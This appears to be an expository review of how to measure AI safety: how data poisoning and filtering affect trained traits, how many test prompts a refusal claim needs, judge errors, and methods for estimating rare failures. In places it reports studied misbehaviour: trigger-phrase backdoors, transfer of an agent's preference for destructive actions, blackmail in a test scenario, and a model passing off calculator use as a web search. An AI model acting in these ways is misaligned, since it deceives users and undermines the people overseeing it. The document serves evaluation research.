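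The effect in this experiment depended on the number of bad documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the phrase, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence about what should follow. The design was strong, with 72 models and three random seeds per configuration. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours such as getting around safety training.

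The share of bad data did matter in some earlier experiments that Clarke and colleagues cite. In one, a hidden behaviour failed to take hold in RLHF when less than about 5% of the preference data was bad. In another, on subliminal learning, taking a quarter of the data from a teacher without the trait almost stopped the trait from spreading. Adding good data can therefore weaken the effect of bad examples, leave it unchanged or strengthen it. The effect depends on whether the good data covers the same situations as the bad, and on what it shows the model doing there.

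### Removing bad examples

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in an informal update in June 2026 that removing every example of an unwanted trait often fails to prevent it. The traits they studied included date confusion, in which Gemini responds as if the year might not be 2026, and a tendency to blackmail someone in a highly artificial test scenario.

The team fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another developer's dataset. Both traits appeared when a different Gemini model had written the answers, but they did not persist when the answers came from the dataset's original sources, two models from other developers. The prompts were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the answers.

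For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two available answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the other models' answers removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same thing happened with blackmail and the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

Dropping the prompts left more than 9,000 other Gemini answers in the data and no examples of how a different model would handle dates. The replacement answers added those examples. This explanation fits the results, but the team has not established it and still doesn't know which features of the remaining data transmit the traits. The results are preliminary. They matter for Gemini because Google DeepMind had already found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement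 learning.

Other filters have failed because the remaining bad examples looked harmless. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a model trained on the work records of an agent that preferred destructive actions. After a keyword filter, a second language model checked the remaining 1,200 records and removed only one. The preference still transferred, at an average of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% with the keyword filter alone. Results varied widely between runs, so the rise may well be chance. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits.

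Filtering works much better when the aim is to remove knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data. For their largest models, this reduced medical ability about as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. This agrees with the earlier experiment on hazardous biology. A model can't easily work out medical facts it has never seen, but it can pick up a general manner from almost any of a teacher's answers.

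### What to report besides the size

To describe a fine-tuning dataset usefully, a developer should first count the distinct prompts and answers left after removing near-copies, and list the tasks, subjects and formats they cover. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) found that the choice of examples matters, as LIMA did when it compared varied and uniform questions. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues added safety examples to 20,000 general ones and scored the model's answers to harmful prompts from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). The average score was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 chosen at random, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across types of harm. Random selection would have needed roughly 200 examples to do as well. With 1,000 examples, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.53, so careful selection mattered most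 when there were few safety examples.

The developer should count contrast cases separately, by listing the simplest wrong rules the model could learn from the data, such as "refuse alarming words", "refuse anything about chemicals" or "refuse in short answers", and recording how many examples contradict each one. No such list can be complete, but if no examples contradict an obvious rule, that is a clear warning that the model may learn it.

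The description should also include who or what wrote the answers. Askin and colleagues studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Changing the data while keeping the same misaligned teacher changed how much misalignment the student inherited, but the teacher still determined which subjects and tasks were most affected. Human-written answers can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and their co-authors fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had posted online, and even the most upvoted answers led to some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted led to more.

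Finally, the developer should describe everything else in the training mixture, including data from earlier stages where possible. The 5,000 number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues had either no visible effect or a large one, depending on the other training data. This year's results may not hold if the developer reuses the 1,000 refusals in a different mixture next year.

With these details, a reader could compare the developer's 1,000 examples with the rival's 10,000. If all 10,000 are refusals of requests with alarming words, they do no more to teach the rival's model the right rule than 100 would. A smaller set with 200 well-chosen contrast cases might do much better. The test prompts need the same check, because if all 500 are harmful requests with alarming words, a model that has learned the wrong rule can still pass all of them.

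## How many test prompts does a claim need?

Suppose the developer has fixed that problem, so the 500 test prompts are a random sample of harmful requests, some in alarming words and some in mild ones, and the model refuses them all. The number of test prompts then limits how high the model's failure rate on such requests can still be.

### No failures in 500 prompts

If a model fails on a share $p$ of harmful requests, it handles one random request safely with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent requests with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

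$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 500 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.6%, or about one failure in 167 requests. One failure would have raised the limit to about 0.95%, and five to about 2.1%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) later applied it to keyhole surgery, where surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death. None of the series it covered included a major blood vessel injury that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. The upper limit on the risk of such an injury still ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, with the high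 values coming from very small series.

The limit is easy to misuse. It is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean test, so it reflects the size of the test more than the safety of the model. If two developers find no failures, one with 500 prompts and the other with 5,000, the second gets a limit ten times lower even if the models are equally safe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when people use them as estimates in further calculations. Multiplying the 0.6% limit from the 500-prompt test by a million requests gives a ceiling of 6,000 failures, and the real number could be far lower.

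The 0.6% is also a one-sided limit, so the whole 5% chance of error is on the side of understating the risk. A two-sided 95% interval splits that chance between its two ends, and its upper end is about 0.74% for the same test. A developer can report either limit if they say which one they used.

### When the usual error bar fails

Many reports of test results use a different formula. If $\hat{p}$ is the measured failure rate, the normal approximation gives the 95% interval

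$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends intervals of this type for language model tests, which are often reported without error bars. They work well for a test with thousands of questions and a middling score. If a safety test finds no failures, though, $\hat{p}$ is zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero and the developer appears to have proved that the model never fails.

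Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often these intervals contain the true score by simulating 80,000 small tests of models whose true scores they had chosen. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.) With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often.

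That average covers true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Safety tests are a harder case because the true failure rate is close to zero. If a model fails 1% of the time, 37% of tests with 100 prompts will have no failures, and in each of those tests the formula gives an interval that excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works better than the normal approximation when the failure rate is near zero, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. With no failures in 500 prompts, the upper end is about 0.76% for the Wilson interval and 0.73% for the Bayesian one. Each takes one line of code to compute. They decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the case and the better methods have no drawback on large tests.

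### Telling two models apart

Developers often want to claim that a new model is safer than the old one. Supporting that claim takes many more test prompts than showing that one model's failure rate is below a given limit.

A comparison can go wrong in two ways. It can report a difference when the models are equally safe (a false positive), or it can miss a real difference (a false negative). Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false positive. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, called the effect size, and 80% is a common target. If the two models' failure rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, and each model gets its own random prompts, the number of prompts needed per model is about

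$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false positive rate when the developer tests only whether the new model is better, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, small differences take many more prompts to detect.

Suppose new training halves the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The formula gives 3,679 prompts per model, the figure Kaur reports. With that many prompts, the developer would expect about 37 failures from the old model and 18 from the new one, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce. With 500 prompts per model, the expected counts are 5 and 2.5, and the power is about 23%, so the developer would probably miss the improvement.

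When failures are rarer, even large differences can go undetected. If the developer's model fails 0.1% of the time and the rival's fails 0.01% of the time, there is a 58% chance that both will complete 500 prompts without a failure. Two clean results are therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

Showing that a model's failure rate is below 1% takes only 299 prompts if none of them produces a failure, since a model that fails 1% of the time would have just under a 5% chance of such a result ($0.99^{299} < 0.05$). But 299 is a bit misleading for planning, because it assumes that the model passes. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the claim, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. To have an 80% chance, its failure rate would need to be below about 0.075%. A fairer test for the 0.5% model would use around 2,000 prompts and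 allow up to 12 failures. The 0.5% model would pass this test about 79% of the time, and a model that fails 1% of the time would pass it about 4% of the time.

Testing both models on the same prompts usually makes a comparison more precise. Some prompts are hard for every model, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the developer subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. In one of his examples, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing them cuts the variance of the difference by a third.

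The saving can be larger for rare failures. Suppose the new model fixes half of the old model's failures and introduces no new ones. Only the prompts where the two models differ count as evidence, and five fixes with no new failures would happen by chance one time in 32. A test of about 1,350 prompts has an 80% chance of finding at least five fixes, compared with the 3,679 prompts needed for each model in an unpaired comparison. The real saving will be smaller, because the new model will usually fail on some prompts that the old one handled, if only by chance.

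### How much should a clean result change a belief?

An upper limit doesn't tell a reader how much to change their mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, this time between two failure rates. One rate, $p$, would be worrying, and the other is half of it:

$$\frac{P(\text{clean test} \mid p)}{P(\text{clean test} \mid p/2)} = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

For the developer's 500 clean responses and a worrying rate of 1%, the ratio is 0.08. Someone who thought 1% and 0.5% were equally likely should now consider 0.5% about 12 times as likely as 1%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.78, and the odds shift by a factor of only 1.3. If it is 0.01%, the same result barely changes the odds, because a model with that rate or half that rate would give 500 clean responses nearly every time.

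For each claim, Kaur's table gives the number of independent prompts a developer must run without failure to support it.

| Claim supported by a clean test | Worrying rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of this rate against half of it fall 2-fold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
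| The odds fall 10-fold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall 100-fold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The relevant row depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's example is a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and starts with even odds. That regulator needs a 100-fold shift in the odds. For a worrying rate of 1%, this takes 915 prompts, which is easy to run. At 0.01% it takes more than 92,000, and claims about much rarer failures need other kinds of evidence.

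A clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. For a test of 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that the two are equally strong when the failure rate that would be worrying is about 0.13%. If the worrying rate is higher than that, the clean result is stronger. At a worrying rate of 1%, a single failure is even mildly reassuring, because a model that fails 1% of the time should have failed about five times.

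Kaur also audited eight widely used test suites. Their power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% was well below 80% in every case, ranging from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. AdvBench and HarmBench, the two most cited collections of harmful requests, had 22.6% and 18.7%. But seven of the eight had more than the 299 prompts needed to show that one model's failure rate is below 1%, though none had the 2,995 needed to show that it is below 0.1%.

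The failure rates in this audit are assumptions, which Kaur took from published estimates and applied equally to every suite. The audit compares suites only by their number of prompts, so it doesn't show how often any real model fails or which suite has the best questions. The suites also measure different things. XSTest measures over-refusal, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur says that the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates, but that the suites are adequate at 1% and inadequate at 0.01% across the plausible range. This conclusion about adequacy follows from the formula.

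Readers often can't do these calculations themselves. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Everything so far assumes independent prompts. In practice, a tester may write 50 harmful requests and phrase each one in ten ways. If the model refuses the first version, it will probably refuse the other nine, so they add less information than nine new requests would.

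The design effect measures the loss. If there are $m$ prompts in each family, then

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho \qquad\qquad \text{effective sample size} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar the results are within a family. It is 0 if results from the same family are no more alike than results from different families, and 1 if the prompts in a family always pass or fail together. With ten prompts per family and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is 1.9, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent ones.

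Real values of $\rho$ vary widely. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured it in two tests of ability and found about 0.74 for school mathematics problems made by putting new names and numbers into a template, and about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same code repository. The table shows what such values would mean for the developer's clean test if the 500 prompts were 50 families of ten.

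| $\rho$ | Where the value comes from | Effective prompts | Upper limit on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent prompts | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.037 | Tasks from one code repository (Qiu) | 375 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | An illustration (Kaur) | 263 | 1.1% |
| 0.74 | Versions of one mathematics problem (Qiu) | 65 | 4.5% |
| 1 | Exact copies | 50 | 5.8% |

These limits are rough because the design effect describes how much an average varies, and Kaur warns against treating the effective sample size as a true count. For a published figure, Kaur recommends a model that gives each family its own failure rate. Still, the developer's 0.6% could really be 0.8% or 4.5%, depending on how the prompts were written.

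Qiu also had a small mathematics model answer 100 problems per test and varied the number of templates behind them. The score's standard deviation across random tests was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten versions of each. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the shared templates, were just as narrow with ten templates, so the share that contained the right score fell from 99% to 51%.

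The usual correction is to use clustered standard errors, which account for correlation between results within each family. Miller calculated them for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and got an error bar three times as wide as the one that treats the questions as independent. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, DROP's questions gave about as much precision as a ninth as many independent questions would.

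This correction can't help when the model passes every prompt, because the results then don't vary within families or between them, so the test contains no information about $\rho$. Qiu found a similar weakness in tests that draw on very few sources. One way to correct the intervals is to resample whole sources from the test, but when all 40 programming tasks came from a single repository, none of the intervals made this way contained the right score.

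Qiu's remedy is to estimate $\rho$ from earlier results. Public results from ten randomly chosen programming systems predicted, to within 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary on tests that used two or more repositories. A safety developer could do the same with an older or weaker model that did fail on some of the prompts. The mathematics and programming figures are poor substitutes, since there's no particular reason to expect refusals to have the same correlation. Writing 500 separate requests would avoid most of this problem, though it takes more work than rephrasing 50.

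### The same prompt, asked again

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how much a model's answers change from one try to the next. It put 876 harmful requests to four small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, the 20 responses did not all get the same label for 18% to 28% of the requests.

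Part of this instability comes from mixing temperatures and part from the middle category. At the highest temperature alone, the label changed across the five seeds for 13% to 24% of requests. With only two categories, the average across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial help counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% when it counted as safe. Labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, probably because it's unclear how harmful those requests are, and hardly changed for requests about self-harm. So the instability in these small models is real but concentrated in borderline requests, and Larsen didn't test larger models.

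Larsen concludes that testing each prompt once is unreliable and recommends at least three responses per prompt. For one of the models, a single response matched the most common label for its prompt 92.5% of the time. The advice is good for a developer who wants to know which prompts are dangerous, but repeated testing matters less for the overall failure rate, because chance refusals on some prompts offset chance failures on others.

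Miller's formula shows how to divide a fixed budget. If the tester collects $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\text{variance between prompts} + (\text{variance within a prompt})/K}{n}$$

Adding prompts shrinks both terms, while adding responses per prompt shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, going from one response per prompt to two cuts the variance by a third, and adding more responses can never cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of prompts halves it. With a budget of 500 responses, the developer was therefore right to use 500 prompts once each, provided the claim is about the failure rate per response.

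Repeats matter when a user can keep trying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of harmful requests each succeed one time in ten and the rest never do. The failure rate per response is 0.5%, but someone who tries every request 20 times will get harmful help with about 4.4% of them, nearly nine times the per-response rate. In Larsen's data, among requests that a model complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before a success was two. A developer who wants to claim that a model withstands repeated attempts has to test repeated attempts and count each prompt, with all its attempts, as one trial.

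### Mistakes by the judge

A larger test doesn't reduce the errors of the model that judges the responses. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Llama judge marked 5.6% of the responses as full compliance and the Claude judge marked 8.3%. More prompts wouldn't close that gap, because both judges labelled the same text. *ShallowDefend* likewise found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual responses, and cautions against treating any one judge's rate as the true rate.

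A judge can also give different labels to identical text. Larsen examined prompts to which a model had given exactly the same answer five times. The Claude judge gave mixed labels for 9 of 154 such prompts with one model, but for only 1 of 643 with another. A judge that is reliable on one model's answers may therefore be much less reliable on another's.

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. *The First Positive* gives a medical example of a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. A safety developer can catch false alarms by having a person read every flagged response, which is practical because few responses are flagged.

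Missed failures are the bigger worry after a clean test, because there are no flagged responses to check. The judge that Guan, Chen and Pan checked by hand flagged 2.3% of safe responses, which would mean about 12 false alarms in 500 safe answers. If the developer's judge raised none, it may be accurate or too lenient. If it catches only half of real failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to 1.2%. To find out, the developer could mix known harmful responses with safe ones and count how many of the harmful ones the judge catches.

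### Prompts from a different source

The limit a test establishes applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts, however large the test is. Extending it to users' requests requires an assumption about how those requests relate to the test prompts.

If no kind of request is more than $c$ times as common among users as it is in the test source, the failure rate in use is at most $c$ times the rate in the test source. If $c$ is 10, the developer's limit of 0.6% becomes 6% for users, and it would take 5,000 prompts with no failures to bring it back down to 0.6%. Knowing $c$ is difficult because it takes information about what users send.

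The gap Kaur measured between safety test prompts and real chatbot queries suggests $c$ could be large. The gap was about the same size whether Kaur compared the prompts' words or used a neural network to compare their meanings. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the queries, so a model that passes both hasn't necessarily been tested on the range of real use.

Because those queries were ordinary traffic, the comparison leaves out deliberate attacks, including those disguised with codes, role-play or less common languages. These requests matter most for safety. Kaur argues that collecting a large public set of real attacks should come before expanding existing collections.

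A developer whose model is already in use could draw test prompts from its own traffic, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and keep $c$ close to 1 for the kinds of requests people already send. But if attackers invent a kind of request that the test source never produces, no finite $c$ is enough. If such requests came to make up 2% of the harmful requests users send, even a million clean test responses couldn't guarantee a failure rate below 2%.

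## What can be said about failures too rare to appear in a test?

Even if the test prompts come from the right source, a model that fails once in 100,000 responses has a 98% chance of producing 2,000 test responses without a failure. Over a million responses, the same model will fail about ten times. A test with no failures in 2,000 responses gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.15% by the rule of three, which is 150 times the model's true failure rate.

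### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

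Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for driverless cars. Driving in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death ($3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

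Even when engineers fix each failure as it appears, reaching the required reliability can still take an impractical amount of testing. Engineers can plot how reliability improves with each fix and extend the curve, much as developers extend learning curves. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as researchers removed bugs. The curve implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight standard, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

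Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. Common faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. In one military control system, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and another long run without failures seems to be the only way to rule that out. This problem is probably worse for language models, because retraining on a few failures can change the response to any prompt.

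Language models have a big advantage over flight software because a developer can run many copies cheaply. Butler and Finelli's formula allows for this. A system that receives one input a month in use, but can process ten a second in a test, could reach their standard in 16 days. But they also point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. A developer may be able to afford a million responses from a language model, but a million varied prompts and a judge that makes almost no mistakes are much harder to get.

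Evidence from before the test can help, but for very low failure rates it has to do nearly all the work. Suppose a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and has earlier evidence worth as much as $b$ clean responses. After $n$ clean test responses, the probability that the next $m$ will also be clean is

$$\frac{b+n+1}{b+n+m+1}$$

With no earlier evidence, 500 clean responses give an even chance that the next 500 will be clean, but only a 0.05% chance that the next million will be. An even chance for the next million would require $b$ to be about 999,500. Littlewood and Strigini consider other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice and models of a system's structure. They conclude that combining such evidence with testing should let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough for the most demanding uses. Kalra and Paddock likewise call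 for other methods, such as simulation, alongside test driving.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Newer methods for language models get more out of each prompt than a pass or a fail. Two prompts may both produce refusals in a test, although one has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other has a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the riskiest prompts in a small sample to forecast the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger one:

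1. Draw a sample of prompts, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each. This takes either many responses per prompt or a calculation from the model's own token probabilities.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest of the 1,000 marks the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and the tenth highest marks the riskiest 1 in 100.
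4. Plot these scores against the logarithm of their rarity (1,000 for the highest, 100 for the tenth) and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the larger number of prompts, and convert the score back into a probability.

A straight line on this plot means that the worst of $n$ prompts has an elicitation probability given by

$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(n) = K n^{-d}$$

where the fit determines $K$ and $d$. Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest has one in 10,000. The left-hand side falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or to two thirds of its value, when the rarity goes up tenfold. If that continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce the behaviour 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 will produce it 1.7% of the time. (A real fit would use all ten scores.)

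The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type, for which the line is straight far enough into the tail. They support this by analogy with pretraining, where a model's prediction error falls as a power of the training effort. The analogy makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it, and a sample of 1,000 prompts may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.

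The method was tested on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When it used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and 34% were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

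Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full responses and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, although the probabilities were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors. This result is more encouraging for a developer because users receive full responses.

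Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for prompts from a different source, or for attackers who adapt to the model. A smooth curve can also miss a failure with a separate cause. For example, if no prompt in the sample contains the phrase that triggered gibberish in the poisoning experiment, the ten highest scores may reveal nothing about the phrase's effect.

### Sampling from a less safe model

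Forecasts of this kind need the elicitation probability of each prompt, which is expensive to measure when it is very low. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They collect responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each response to correct for the alteration. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model gives response $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered version does, the estimate from $k$ responses is

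$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one.

Suppose the original model gives harmful help in one of every 10,000 responses to the request for help with reading a neighbour's email. The figures below are invented and treat each kind of response as a single text. In practice, the weight is calculated from the probability of each exact text.

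| Response | Original model | Altered version | Weight | Expected in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions straight away | 0.00004 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 40 |
| A warning, then instructions | 0.00006 | 0.05 | 0.0012 | 5 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.55 | not needed | 55 |

With the expected numbers, the estimate is $(40 \times 0.0001 + 5 \times 0.0012)/100$, which is the correct 0.0001. There is a 99% chance that a hundred responses from the original model would include no harmful ones.

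The weighted estimate becomes unreliable when the altered version rarely gives some of the harmful responses that the original would give. Suppose the altered version almost never includes a warning, so the middle row's probability falls from 0.05 to 0.0001 and its weight becomes 0.6. In 99% of runs, 100 samples will contain no such response, and the estimate will be about 0.00004, less than half the true value. In the other 1%, a single such response will raise the estimate to about 0.006, 60 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many runs, but this doesn't much help a developer who does only one.

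Angell and colleagues build the altered version by weakening a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusal. More weakening produces more harmful responses but also moves the altered version further from the original, which makes the estimates more variable. So they search for the best amount of weakening, mix in the original model's word probabilities, and can switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

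In tests on 313 harmful requests and five small models, the method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses per request, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also gives much smaller estimates, including one of five in a trillion, but 10,000 ordinary responses are too few to check a figure that small.

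The judge's errors also limit the method. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers used ordinary sampling to draw 10,000 responses per request, the judge called at least one response harmful for 74.0% of requests. But a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and importance sampling doesn't correct those mistakes.

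In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 50 million responses from a very small model to each of 20 ordinary prompts, so they knew what its rare responses looked like. They then compared ways of building an altered model that produces the same rare responses more often, and found none that was both accurate and needed little computation. Changing the model's internal activity, as Angell and colleagues do, worked for some behaviours and failed for others. The behaviours were simple, such as swearing or switching language, and refusal may be easier to alter cleanly. A developer should still check the weights against ordinary sampling on prompts where failures are common enough to count.

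An accurate estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The researchers then predicted the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests well, using estimates from the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably included versions of the same requests, which made the prediction easier.

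### Reaching the tail in steps

Importance sampling requires access to the model's parameters, but a more recent method needs only its responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (September 2026) break one rare event into a series of more common ones. They test 1,000 prompts and keep the 10% with the most severe responses. They then make small changes to these prompts, keep only changes whose responses are at least as severe as that cut-off, and repeat the process from the new set. Each completed step multiplies the probability by 0.1.

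They applied this to responses that run far too long. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 responses. The same number of ordinary samples would have contained only about one that long.

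The method gave similar results to direct sampling in four comparisons, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events. Their smallest estimates are around one in 10,000. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually. Length is ideal, but many safety failures have no intermediate degrees. For example, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't.

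The estimates apply to artificial prompts, which the researchers make by using a second model to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens. With a different second model, the estimated rate of overlong responses for one Nemotron model fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. The researchers therefore describe their figures as controlled comparisons, not as rates that users would see.

### Replaying real conversations

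OpenAI estimates how often users would see a new model misbehave by replaying past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last response and have the new model write another. Another model then checks the new responses for known kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the predictions were.

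OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors seem to come from differences between the simulated software and the real product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

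Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and a test planned in advance showed no general advantage. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, which are the cases that matter most.

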